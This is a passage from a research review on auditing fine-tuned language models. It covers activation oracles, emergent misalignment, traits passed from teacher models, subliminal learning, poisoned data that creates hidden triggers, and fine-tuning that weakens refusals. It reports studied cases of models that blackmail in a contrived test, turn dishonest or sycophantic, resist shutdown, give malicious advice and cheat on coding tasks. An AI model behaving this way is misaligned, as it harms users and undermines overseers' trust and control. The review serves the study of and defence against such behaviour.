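The oracles nevertheless worked on fine-tunes. They named the secret word of the guessing-game models 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used model internals. On models trained to give risky advice, an oracle given the activation differences matched the Activation Difference Lens. Its average grade was 2 out of 5, which again meant that it identified the subject but little more.

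*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that oracles are hard to evaluate because they could get answers right by reconstructing the text behind the activations and reasoning from that. Karvonen and colleagues tested for this with models fine-tuned on facts about 100 invented people. The text contained only a name, so the person's favourite food had to come from the fine-tuned model. Accuracy rose from about 5% without oracle training to 14% for the open models, and reached 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The oracles were therefore reading something beyond the text. But the open fine-tunes answered over 80% of such questions when asked directly, so asking a model may work better if it isn't hiding anything.

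A wrong answer from an oracle can look just like a right one. Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often answer even when confidence is low, and *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found that an oracle's stated confidence can fail to reflect the uncertainty in its activations. An oracle's failure to mention something is also hard to interpret. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation contains from what the oracle can put into words, and describes blind spots for particular concepts. In a LessWrong discussion of *Activation Oracles*, one of its authors conceded that the method would probably miss a rare behaviour that left no sign in the activations supplied.

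Reading the weights directly might avoid that last problem. *LoRAcles* trains language models that take a LoRA adapter's weights as input and answer questions about them. To get enough examples, it trains up to 100,000 LoRAs on small sets of ordinary documents and asks about those documents. It reports the best results yet on AuditBench and the first non-trivial success at describing triggers based on meaning. Its models still invent behaviours and report only the most prominent changes, so they are of limited use on broad fine-tunes.

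### What makes a self-description evidence

*(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* reports that the helpful-only version of Haiku that was trained on documents often described itself as HHH (helpful, honest and harmless) when asked "Were you trained to be HHH or H-only?" Anyone who relied on that answer would have inferred the wrong tuning target.

The answer does fit the starting model, which had been trained to be harmless. The fine-tune may have changed what Haiku does while leaving much of its earlier persona in place. Haiku may also have guessed from the question, since HHH is the more familiar description of an assistant. A correct answer would have been weak evidence too, because the fine-tuning included conversations about the new constitution, and the model could have learned what to say about itself separately from how to act.

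Four checks help to separate these explanations. The table gives the result each explanation predicts in an idealised case.

| Check | Answer reflects the learned behaviour | Guess from the question | Trained persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the starting model | Different answer | Same answer | Same answer, if the persona is older than the fine-tune |
| Reverse the order of the options or reword them | No change | Often changes | No change |
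| Train a comparison model on the opposite behaviour, without self-descriptions | Answer reverses | No change | No change |
| Train a comparison model on self-descriptions alone | No change | No change | Answer follows the new description |

For Haiku, the first two checks require only chat access to both models. If the original model's answer is also HHH, however the question is worded, an inherited persona becomes the most likely explanation.

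A model's predictions about itself can also become more accurate without any gain in self-knowledge. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) controls for this by predicting a model's behaviour from the average of other models. If fine-tuning raises the accuracy of a model's self-predictions from 60% to 70%, and that of the average from 62% to 71%, only one point of the ten-point gain is specific to the model. The other nine points arise because its behaviour has become more typical. On one test of discrimination, *Strangers to Themselves* found that self-reports improved after fine-tuning, but so did the predictions from the average.

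Kutsyk and Zieliński tested whether reports depend on the learned behaviour by stopping the French-switching training at five points and fitting a new adapter at each. At most 8% of prompts produced a correct report when the model had barely learned to switch languages, but more than 50% did once it switched reliably. An adapter that only summarised the training data should have succeeded at all five points. This is good evidence that the reports depended on what the model had learned, though it covers only one behaviour.

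Evidence from reversing the training is more ambiguous. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) found that misaligned models called themselves more harmful, and that they did so less after further training made them safer. The effect was weaker and less consistent in models trained on code. The models' self-descriptions changed along with their behaviour, but the later training could have restored a harmless persona as well as harmless behaviour.

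With access to the weights, an investigator may be able to check how the model produced its answer. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained models to make choices that followed a hidden preference. They then compared the internal components that mattered when the models chose with those that mattered when the models described the preference. The overlap was significantly higher in models whose descriptions were accurate. They tested this only in a restricted setting. The comparison also requires a task that brings out the behaviour, which an investigator may not have for an undocumented model.

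## Traits that appear without being trained for

A behaviour can be new since the starting model and appear reliably in tests yet be unrelated to the tuning target, so an investigator who assumes it was the target can guess wrong. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, recount that a business-skills dataset made the deployed Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) describes earlier work in which training on various beneficial values made models more validating and sycophantic.

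### Emergent misalignment

In the best-studied case, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o in 2025 on 6,000 Python requests, each paired with a response containing a security flaw that the assistant did not mention. According to their abstract, quoted in Willison (2025), the model then asserted that AI should enslave humans and gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to coding.

The measured rate depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the original study's 20% came from eight questions the researchers had picked because the answers were interesting. The rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

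*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., OpenAI, 2025) measured misalignment with 44 questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. A GPT-4o grader counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Just wanting more power didn't count. The researchers resampled incoherent answers and read some of the high-scoring answers from every model they called misaligned.

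Fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad advice in any of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, produced broad misalignment, while good advice on the same subjects did not. When someone asked the car-advice model for quick ways to make money, its first suggestion was to rob a bank. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect on o3-mini, a reasoning model, which sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona in its reasoning traces.

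The misaligned answers seldom reveal the subject of the training data. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, 90% of the misaligned answers from a model trained on reckless extreme-sports advice were not about sport. Training on insecure code led to more mentions of finance than training on bad financial advice did, so someone guessing the subject from the answers could easily pick the wrong dataset.

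Judges also mark some answers as misaligned when they aren't. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* gives the example of a small model that got a bad mark because it knew too little about electrical outlets.

### Persona features

To find what had changed inside the models, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on GPT-4o's activations on pretraining text. They compared each feature's average strength on the 44 questions before and after fine-tuning, then steered with the 1,000 features whose strength had increased most.

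The feature with the most control over misalignment, named the "toxic persona", responded to speech by morally questionable characters. Several others responded to sarcasm. Strengthening the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

Wang and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches a model many characters, including malicious ones. A model can predict bad car advice better by leaning towards a character who would give it, and that character has other bad habits. This resembles the overfitting in the cake models, which leaned towards cakes regardless of the text.

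The toxic persona feature sometimes rose before the misalignment score did. When 5% of the training examples were bad, the feature had already risen substantially, but the score was still 0%. Misaligned answers appeared only when bad examples made up at least 25% of the health advice data or 75% of the code data. A model trained to cheat on coding problems also scored 0% on the main test, but the feature was raised and other tests found that the model had become more deceptive.

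OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) found that training on bad advice also weakened several features related to giving helpful answers. The feature that weakened most is especially active on the marker that opens an assistant's message. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model while keeping the answers coherent. Weakening these helpful features in the original model did much less to cause misalignment, so they seem to protect against the toxic persona rather than being its direct opposite.

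The toxic persona feature perfectly separated the aligned models from the misaligned ones. But Wang and colleagues had ranked the features using nine of those misaligned models, so the perfect score comes partly from testing the feature on models used to rank it. They also acknowledge that their audit was easy because they already knew the behaviour and had questions that brought it out. An investigator could easily check an unfamiliar model for this feature, but would find it harder to identify the equivalent feature for a trait nobody has described.

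### Overtraining and the single fine-tune

Schreiber and Goldstein tested how common emergent misalignment is. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, because any fine-tuning can make a model somewhat less aligned. Each model then completed 240 unfinished sentences three times. One sentence was about what the speaker would do if someone betrayed their trust. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described threatening the person with a gun after training on insecure code.

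Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 to 10. The table shows how much lower the insecure-code version scored in two training runs with different random seeds.

| Model | Parameters | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
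| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |
| Seven others | 4 to 120 billion | Not significant | Not significant |

Only the first two models were consistently misaligned, but that count depends on the significance test. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base's result was not significant in its first run, even though the difference was larger than in either of Qwen3-235B's runs. The choice of insecure code also matters. Wang and colleagues got more misalignment from bad advice, and other researchers have used bad advice to produce it in much smaller models. Two in 12 is a reasonable estimate for this dataset and recipe, but it shouldn't be read as the general rate.

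Schreiber and Goldstein then looked at checkpoints saved during training. In the runs that ended in misalignment, the last checkpoint without a significant difference had already learned an average of 93% of the coding task. DeepSeek-V3.1 stayed close to its secure-code version until step 8 of 40, then deteriorated sharply. They conclude that emergent misalignment comes from continuing to train a model after it has learned the task, which they call overtraining even though each model saw the data only once.

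The timing supports their explanation, but a checkpoint with no significant difference may still have changed. OpenAI's toxic persona feature became more active while sampled misalignment was at zero. Schreiber and Goldstein similarly found that the early checkpoint of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained model under adversarial prompts, so stopping early had made its misalignment harder to see but had not prevented it.

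The absence of misalignment in a single fine-tuned model is little evidence about its training data, because seven models showed no significant effect from the same insecure code. If the model is misaligned, the cause may be the length of training or the random seed as much as the examples. If the developer released intermediate checkpoints, testing them could show whether the trait appeared with the main skill or afterwards. A second fine-tune on harmless examples of the same subject would help separate the effect of bad content from that of fine-tuning in general.

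An untargeted trait can also depend on the starting model's earlier training. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) fine-tuned models towards one behaviour, such as naming the owl as their favourite animal, and measured a second behaviour that the data never targeted. The second behaviour increased only in models that had first gone through a "formation" stage linking the two. After that stage alone, both behaviours were at or near zero, so an investigator who tested the starting model would have missed the link and attributed both behaviours entirely to the latest fine-tune.

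### Traits inherited from a teacher

A model that learns from a teacher's responses in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) may also pick up traits the developer didn't want. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* examined three such traits in Gemini 3 Flash. The model sometimes doubted that the year was 2026, expressed negative emotion when users repeatedly told it it was wrong, and used blackmail in a highly contrived test.

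The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on answers to the same 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's training data, varying the source of the answers. Date confusion and blackmail persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, but not when they came from Olmo's original data or from two other companies' models. Negative emotion depended much less on the source of the answers and fell when the prompts changed, so the three traits probably don't share a single cause.

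One remedy is to delete the examples that seem responsible for a trait. Google DeepMind picked out the 734 prompts where Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date, and the 540 where either answer involved role-play.

| Change to Gemini's training answers | Date confusion (date prompts) | Blackmail (role-play prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the selected prompts | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
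| Keep them, with Olmo's answers | Trait disappeared | Trait disappeared |

Deletion leaves the model without guidance on those prompts, so it can fall back on habits it learned from Gemini's other answers. Olmo's answers teach it a different habit. Google DeepMind suspects that Gemini blackmails in the test because it tends to role-play, which would explain how answers without blackmail could pass the behaviour on. The researchers don't know whether the model infers a whole persona from the remaining answers or generalises from milder versions of the trait.

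Olmo may have scored near zero on blackmail for lack of ability, since it rarely identified blackmail as an option. But the difficulty with deletion extends beyond Gemini. Rosser and Lee's *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* found that targeted filtering had little effect on most of the behaviours it studied in Olmo, including bold formatting and telling users that their feelings are valid.

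Inherited traits make it harder to infer the tuning target of any model trained on another model's output. A developer could remove every example of date confusion from the training data and still release a model that confuses dates, so the trait doesn't show that the data contained such examples. It may be better evidence of which model wrote the answers. Date confusion could be a small clue that Gemini was the teacher, alongside the sentence-by-sentence evidence from provenance tracing.

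### Subliminal learning

One possible explanation for inherited traits is subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from data that seem unrelated to it. Qureshi, summarising an interview with the researcher Owain Evans, describes a teacher that preferred owls and wrote sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too, even though the researchers had filtered out numbers associated with owls. The cat model from the activation experiments learned its preference in the same way.

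Student models can also pick up traits more serious than a favourite animal. Anthropic reports that students became misaligned after training on a misaligned teacher's reasoning traces, even though the researchers had kept only traces that looked aligned and led to correct answers. Language models could not reliably detect the hidden traits in such data.

The effect is strongest when teacher and student come from the same base model, and a short calculation suggests why. Let the student start with weights θ₀, and let the teacher have weights θ₀ + Δ, where Δ is small and includes the change that made it like owls. Let J be the matrix that gives the change in the model's outputs on the training text for a small change in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. A training step of size η that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by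 ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this movement and Δ is

Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

To a first approximation, imitating the teacher on any text moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, or at least not away from them. The calculation doesn't guarantee that the student copies the preference for owls. It also fails if the two models began from unrelated weights, because Δ would no longer be a small change from a shared starting point.

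Google DeepMind counts its own results as evidence against subliminal learning because the traits transferred even though Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different weights. The students also showed less date confusion than their teachers but more blackmail, so they weren't simply copying them. Subliminal learning remains a plausible explanation when a developer trains a model on answers from another model with the same starting checkpoint.

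A teacher model may not be necessary. *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers* (Long and Paulo, 2026), a preliminary note, reports shifting models' favourite animals using random numbers that no model had written. The numbers that worked varied between models and even between random seeds. An odd preference in a fine-tuned model might therefore have no meaningful source.

### Predicting side effects from the data

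Reading the training data may not be enough to foresee side effects, because data that looks ordinary can produce unexpected behaviour. In November 2026, Ye and colleagues, from the non-profit Transluce and the University of California, Berkeley, tested this with an automated search for such datasets and found 6,575 of them for eight behaviours. Each had about 150 examples. One set contained everyday questions unrelated to distress, but a small Qwen model trained on it answered criticism with repeated apologies.

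Most of the effects also appeared in other models. When Ye and colleagues trained five other Qwen and Llama models on the datasets, 72% of the datasets raised the behaviour in all five. The figure was 53% for the datasets whose effects AI auditors had found hardest to predict.

Machine-learning researchers then read 64 of the datasets and chose which of the eight behaviours each would produce. They were right 63% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86% of the time. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, because many datasets produced several of the behaviours and any of these counted as correct.

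GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over the researchers is less impressive than it looks, because about 67% of the datasets made the model trained on them more likely to resist shutdown. Someone who gave that answer every time would have beaten the researchers, and GPT-5.6 Sol often gave this answer when it missed the intended behaviour. A fairer test of whether they could identify a particular effect counts only the behaviour each dataset was built to produce. On that test, GPT-5.6 Sol still did far better, scoring 57% to the researchers' 21%, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

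These datasets are small and synthetic, and the effects were often modest. Some didn't reappear when Ye and colleagues repeated the training. The study is good evidence that surprising side effects are easy to find if someone searches for them, but we can't infer from it how often they occur in ordinary fine-tuning.

Transluce is also working on the prediction problem. Its *Research* page lists *Scaling Laws for Finetuning Effect Prediction*, published two days after the dataset study, under its programme to train specialised models that answer questions about other models' behaviour.

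Prediction can already help with real post-training data. Goodfire's *Predictive data debugging* reports that preference training on two public datasets, Dolci and Tulu 3, improved models' general performance but made them more willing to answer harmful requests. Goodfire traced this willingness to particular examples, many of which used a fictional setting to justify an unsafe answer.

However, an auditor who checks examples one at a time could miss a hidden trigger, because the examples' effect can depend on the rest of the training data. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) showed in small models that the same examples can do little in one training set and create a hidden trigger in another.

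### Many training sets, one behaviour

Ye and colleagues' collection includes 1,279 datasets that each made the same model more likely to react to criticism with distress or hostility. Two datasets made by the same method for the same behaviour shared almost no examples, except those from one method. Someone who observed this reaction could rule out datasets that don't produce it, but couldn't tell from the reaction alone which of the 1,279 the developer had used.

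Bayes' rule gives the probability of a training set D after observing a behaviour B:

P(D | B) ∝ P(B | D) × P(D)

The first factor on the right is how often that training produces the behaviour, and the second is how likely that training was before the behaviour was observed. In the invented example below, the behaviour is broad misalignment.

| Candidate training data | Probability before testing | Chance of producing the behaviour | Probability after observing it |
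|---|---|---|---|
| Written to make the model malicious | 1% | 90% | 21% |
| Careless bad advice on one subject | 10% | 30% | 69% |
| Ordinary, accurate examples | 89% | 0.5% | 10% |

Malicious data produce misaligned behaviour most reliably, but careless advice is the more likely explanation because it was more common to begin with. Ordinary data could also be the cause, since Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave some misaligned, slightly incoherent answers after a few steps of training on harmless text written by people.

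Describing the behaviour in more detail narrows the list of candidates further. In OpenAI's experiments, models trained on obviously bad advice gave more absurd or satirical answers than those trained on subtly bad advice, and models trained on insecure code more often mentioned control or violations of privacy. These patterns could make some candidates more likely than others, but each pattern could still come from an untested dataset.

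Even a developer with access to its own training data can struggle to explain why a trait appeared. When Anthropic investigated why Claude 4 chose blackmail in a contrived test, it considered whether its behavioural training had accidentally encouraged this, the habit had spread from other parts of the training, or the safety training had left a gap. All three explanations predicted the blackmail it had already seen, so telling them apart required further experiments on the training.

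## Added behaviours and retained safety dispositions

An investigator has to work out what a fine-tuned model does and when it acquired each behaviour. Researchers commonly assumed that models learn to refuse requests only in post-training, so a refusal looked like a sure sign of safety training.

### Refusals in pretrained models

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) report that Kissane and colleagues contradicted this assumption in 2024. Three pretrained models refused an average of 48% of 100 harmful requests, compared with 90% for their chat versions. These counts relied on phrase matching, which may have missed some of the pretrained models' refusals.

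One explanation is that ChatGPT's answers, including its refusals, have spread across the internet and into newer pretraining data. This probably contributed to the refusals of Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, which read much like a chatbot's. But Meta trained the third model, LLaMA 1 7B, on text from before ChatGPT's release, and it still refused about half of the requests. Even without ChatGPT's answers in the training data, a refusal is a plausible continuation of a text in which someone asks an assistant for help with a crime.

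LLaMA 1 was an exception in other ways too. The pretrained model's refusals were short and blunt, and some were claims that it did not understand or lacked the ability, while its chat version gave long moral explanations. The internal mechanism also seemed to differ between the two versions. Researchers often summarise refusal as a direction in a model's activations, found by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. In Gemma and Qwen, the chat version's direction also controlled refusals in the pretrained model, which suggests that post-training strengthened an existing mechanism. In LLaMA 1 the directions transferred less well, so post-training may have changed the mechanism more.

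Du and colleagues tested whether a pretrained model's refusal direction still works in post-trained models. The pretrained Llama 3.1 8B refused 21% of harmful requests, while Meta's finished assistant refused 98% and a version with only supervised fine-tuning refused 99%. They then added each model's refusal direction to activations on harmless requests to see whether it would cause refusals. The finished assistant refused every harmless request with its own direction but only 8% with the pretrained model's. The supervised version refused 85% with the pretrained model's direction, so some of the pretrained refusal mechanism still worked in that version. By contrast, the direction that separates true statements from false ones was nearly the same in all three models.

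These results make a refusal weak evidence that fine-tuning taught a model to refuse. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has had safety training, then sees it refuse one harmful request. With the 2024 averages, a chat model is about 1.9 times as likely to refuse as a model without safety training (0.90/0.48), so the refusal raises the probability of safety training to only 65%. With the Llama 3.1 figures, the ratio is 4.7 and the probability rises to 82%. If the starting model was an assistant that already refused 98% of such requests, the ratio is close to 1, and the refusal is almost worthless as evidence that the latest fine-tune taught the model to refuse.

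A refusal rate near 100% is more informative, since none of these pretrained models came close. It suggests that some stage of post-training taught the model to refuse, but doesn't show which one. Even a high rate in a model tuned directly from a pretrained one needs a comparison, because *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* reports that training pretrained models on harmless mathematics alone taught them to follow instructions on other subjects too, and that some of the resulting models often refused harmful requests.

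### Why refusals weaken

Weakened refusals are also hard to interpret. A fine-tuned model that answers more harmful requests may no longer distinguish them internally from harmless ones, or it may still distinguish them but refuse them less often. In November 2026, Cao and colleagues used frozen probes to test which had happened in 138 models fine-tuned on harmless data.

The study used eight chat models from five families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The five fine-tuning datasets were Alpaca and Dolly (general instructions), Code-Alpaca (programming), GSM8K (school mathematics) and MedQA (medical exam questions). LoRA fine-tuning of each model on each dataset with three random seeds produced 120 models. Full fine-tuning of two of the starting models on Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca produced another 18.

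Before a chat model answers, software wraps the user's request in a chat template, fixed text that marks where the request ends and the assistant's turn begins. Cao and colleagues read activations at two points: the last token of the request, and the last token of the template, just before the answer. At both points in each starting model, they fitted probes on 432 harmful and 432 harmless requests, then applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned models on 288 new requests of each kind. They measured how far apart the two kinds of request were:

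d′ = (mean score on harmful requests − mean score on harmless requests) / pooled standard deviation

retention = d′ in the fine-tuned model / d′ in the starting model

A retention of 1 means the old probe separates the requests as well as it did before. Cao and colleagues counted refusal as weakened if harmful compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points, which happened in 84 of the 138 models. The table gives median retention for those 84 models and for the other 54.

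| Probe | Request, weakened | Request, kept | Template, weakened | Template, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness, frozen | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Harmfulness, fitted again on each fine-tune | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Harmfulness, frozen, on requests from other sources | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Request length, frozen | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

On the main set of requests, retention at the request's last token stayed between 0.97 and 1.13 in every model, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. Fine-tuning moved the activations at that token, sometimes a long way, but preserved the separation that the probe measured.

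The change appeared at the end of the template. In the models with weakened refusals, the gap between the two average scores shrank to a median of 0.53 times its original size, and the scores became 1.30 times as spread out. Dividing 0.53 by 1.30 gives 0.41, close to the median retention of 0.38. Only the scores for harmful requests had shifted, towards the harmless side. With the starting model's cut-off, the probe missed a median of 39% of harmful requests at the end of the template, compared with at most 3% at the end of the request.

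The harmful requests that a fine-tuned model complied with had drifted furthest toward the harmless ones. On a scale where 0 is the starting model's average for harmless requests and 1 is its average for harmful ones, their median was 0.39 at the end of the template, compared with 0.62 for the harmful requests the model still refused. At the end of the request, the median for those it complied with was still 0.95. The starting model's scores were poor predictors of which requests the fine-tuned model would comply with, so these weren't mainly requests that had been borderline before.

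### The effect of the data, the seed and general change

The effect on refusals varied widely with the kind of harmless data. In the LoRA fine-tunes of seven of the models, Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 cases, Dolly in 18 and Code-Alpaca in 15. Mathematics and medical questions mostly left refusals unchanged, but the mathematics dataset GSM8K raised OLMo-2-13B's harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points. For four of the 40 LoRA combinations of model and dataset, the random seed alone determined whether harmful compliance rose by more than the 10-point threshold.

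Within each of the eight models, the probe at the end of the template showed lower retention in every fine-tune with weakened refusals than in any fine-tune without them, regardless of dataset or seed. In LoRA runs that ended with weakened refusals, median retention had already fallen to 0.50 after 25 of the 200 training steps, when harmful compliance had risen by nine of its eventual 22 points.

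Investigators could therefore use this probe to rank fine-tunes of the same starting model without generating any answers. It is not suitable for comparing fine-tunes of different models. Some Gemma fine-tunes retained only 0.42 to 0.50 although their harmful compliance rose by at most 8 points, while Qwen3-32B retained 0.57 to 0.76 after rises of 11 to 20 points.

Some of the drop is unrelated to safety. The activation at the end of the template determines the first word of the answer, so any fine-tuning is likely to change it. To estimate this general change, Cao and colleagues froze a probe for whether a request was longer than average. Its retention fell to 0.72 in models that kept their refusals and 0.58 in those that didn't. The harmfulness probe retained more than the length probe in the first group and much less in the second, so general change probably doesn't explain the whole pattern.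 Fitting new harmfulness probes recovered part of the loss, so fine-tuning had partly rearranged the information instead of removing it.

The result is less clear on requests from other sources. The probes performed worse on these even in the starting models, partly because the original harmful and harmless requests came from different datasets and so differed in more than harmfulness. Retention at the end of the request also fell to 0.84 in the models with weakened refusals, still far above the 0.46 at the end of the template. The study covers supervised fine-tuning on English data and does not cover behaviour after reinforcement learning.

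### Information that may go unused

A probe can read information that the model doesn't use. Cao and colleagues make no causal claim for either position, so the intact signal at the request doesn't prove that the fine-tuned model still uses it. It also doesn't prove that safety training survived, since they cite work in which probes could already read harmfulness from pretrained models. The results support only the conclusion that these fine-tunes retained the distinction between harmful and harmless requests but weakened the tendency to refuse.

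Steering experiments give some evidence that a retained direction can still affect behaviour. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a Llama 3.3 70B model that became emergently misaligned after training on risky financial data. Its misaligned answers rose from none to 40.7%, and its score on an honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering it with an honesty direction taken from the starting model cut misaligned answers to between 20.8% and 24.2% and raised the honesty score to at least 74.6%. But that score is well above the starting model's, so steering did more than reverse the effect of fine-tuning, and honesty may not behave like harmfulness.

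Training on harmful examples might do more damage than the harmless data did. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten harmful examples and found that the directions behind refusal shifted and that harmful requests activated the original directions less strongly. They measured the mechanism of refusal, not whether the model could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones, so their finding doesn't contradict the frozen-probe result. Cao and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on compliant answers to harmful requests left the harmfulness signal at the request nearly unchanged.

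### What remains in helpful-only models

Helpful-only training deliberately weakens refusals, so it is a harder test of which safety dispositions survive. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* examined five helpful-only models: versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, a version of Qwen3-32B called Jinx, and a version of Qwen3.5 edited to stop refusing.

Most of the helpful-only models complied with almost every harmful request, but Sonnet 4.5 often refused and Opus 4.5 sometimes did. When a user questioned them about a harmful answer they had just given, Jinx and Sonnet 4.5 often expressed regret and called the answer inappropriate. A test of compliance alone would have missed this. The regret probably came from the starting models, which were trained to describe such answers as wrong. The helpful-only training apparently changed what the models did without changing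 how they evaluated it afterwards.

Political answers show the opposite problem: refusals disappear but a related disposition remains. With reasoning switched on, the original Qwen3.5 refused 21% of questions sensitive to the Chinese government and gave pro-government answers to another 72.5%. The edited version refused none and gave pro-government answers to 96.5%, so nearly all the former refusals seem to have become pro-government answers. Jinx still refused some of these questions, and half of its answers were pro-government.

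A further test is to tell the models in the system prompt to refuse harmful requests. Most of the helpful-only models kept complying, even though they could obey other system prompts. If their training had simply taught them to follow instructions, they should have refused, so it probably damaged refusal itself instead of making it depend on instructions. An investigator can easily run this test through any interface that accepts a system prompt.

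The researchers also trained their own models to comply with harmful requests and found many of the same problems. To check whether fine-tuning in general was responsible, they replaced the compliance examples with the same amount of harmless data. Harmful compliance stayed low, and they saw no egregious emergent misalignment, so the compliance examples probably caused the problems.

This control result seems to conflict with the finding that harmless data weakened refusals in most of Cao and colleagues' models. The difference probably comes from the choice of models and data, since fine-tuning on mathematics or medicine usually had little effect in their study either. Harmless data can also amplify a problem that the starting model already has. Wang and colleagues found that their helpful-only version of GPT-4o sometimes recommended suicide to users unprompted, and that fine-tuning it on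 harmless human-written text made this more common. A control fine-tune measures the effect of one harmless dataset on one model, so it isn't a neutral reference.

### Shallow training and character training

The helpful-only study also compared two ways of producing the same compliance. One trained models only on compliance and mathematics. The other added character training based on a written constitution, as with the two versions of Haiku whose reasoning styles differed.

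| Behaviour | Compliance training only | With character training |
|---|---|---|
| Regret after a harmful answer | Very common | Reduced, and very rare with synthetic documents |
| Refusal when the system prompt requires it | Poor | Better |
| Emergent misalignment | Some | Less |
| Support for users' delusions | Common | Still common |

Both kinds of model complied with harmful requests at high rates, and the difference showed only under follow-up questions and contrary instructions. The researchers reasonably interpret the improvement as a deeper character, but the character training covered some of these situations directly. Its constitution specified obedience to safety instructions, for example, and the researchers acknowledge that such behaviours did not come "for free" from a general description. Situations that the training is unlikely to have covered would therefore be a better test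 of depth.

Further training is a more demanding test of added behaviours. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b a character with five rules, including rules against causing harm and gaming evaluations. They then used reinforcement learning that rewarded breaking one of those rules. Halfway through this training in the experiment on harmful requests, the models with character training gave harmful answers to 60% of the test requests, compared with 82% for the original model given the same reinforcement learning. By the end, the rates were about equal. A version whose character training had left out the rule against harm showed about the same delay, so the delay didn't come from that rule.

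Some effects of the character training survived. After learning to cheat on coding tasks, the models with character training still cheated less than the original model on written tasks unlike those they had trained on. The character training had also added a preference for American companies, but this often faded.

The models' reasoning still showed signs of the rule they had learned to break. The models with character training gave 92% of their harmful answers after arguing that their rules didn't apply, for instance because a shiv was "just a small weapon", compared with 34% for the original model. Similar excuses in an undocumented model's reasoning could mean that it was trained to follow a rule and later trained against it. They don't show that the rule still restrains the model, because Khursheed and colleagues found that reminding their models of the constitution did not restore refusals.

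### Whether added behaviours are shallow

These cases give mixed evidence that behaviours added by recent training are shallow and dispositions retained from earlier training are deep. The regret of the helpful-only models fits this pattern, but the frozen-probe study doesn't, since refusals retained from extensive post-training weakened after only 1,600 harmless examples. The distinction between added and retained is also not sharp, because an earlier fine-tune often added the disposition that a later one retains.

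In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tested how well an added value persists through further fine-tuning. They started with a Llama 3.1 8B model with extra training on 3,000 synthetic documents about compassion towards animals, added in mid-training, the stage between pretraining and instruction training. They then fine-tuned it on either general helpfulness data or programming data and measured its compassion with the ANIMA benchmark. In one ANIMA scenario, a farmer asks how to deal with wild horses damaging a pasture, and a judge model checks whether the answer considers the animals' welfare.

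| Training after the animal documents | ANIMA score |
|---|---|
| None | 60.2% |
| Supervised, 5,000 programming examples | 65.2% |
| Supervised, 5,000 helpfulness examples | 35.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, 1,500 programming prompts | 30.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, 1,500 helpfulness prompts | 15.4% |

The original Llama had little of this disposition. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026), a companion study that used an earlier version of the benchmark, found that the model scored 10.2% and that ordinary instruction data raised this only to between 17% and 20%. Most of the compassion was therefore added. It survived supervised training on programming with no significant change, so an added behaviour is not necessarily shallow. The pattern also held on questions in other languages, although all the later training was in English.

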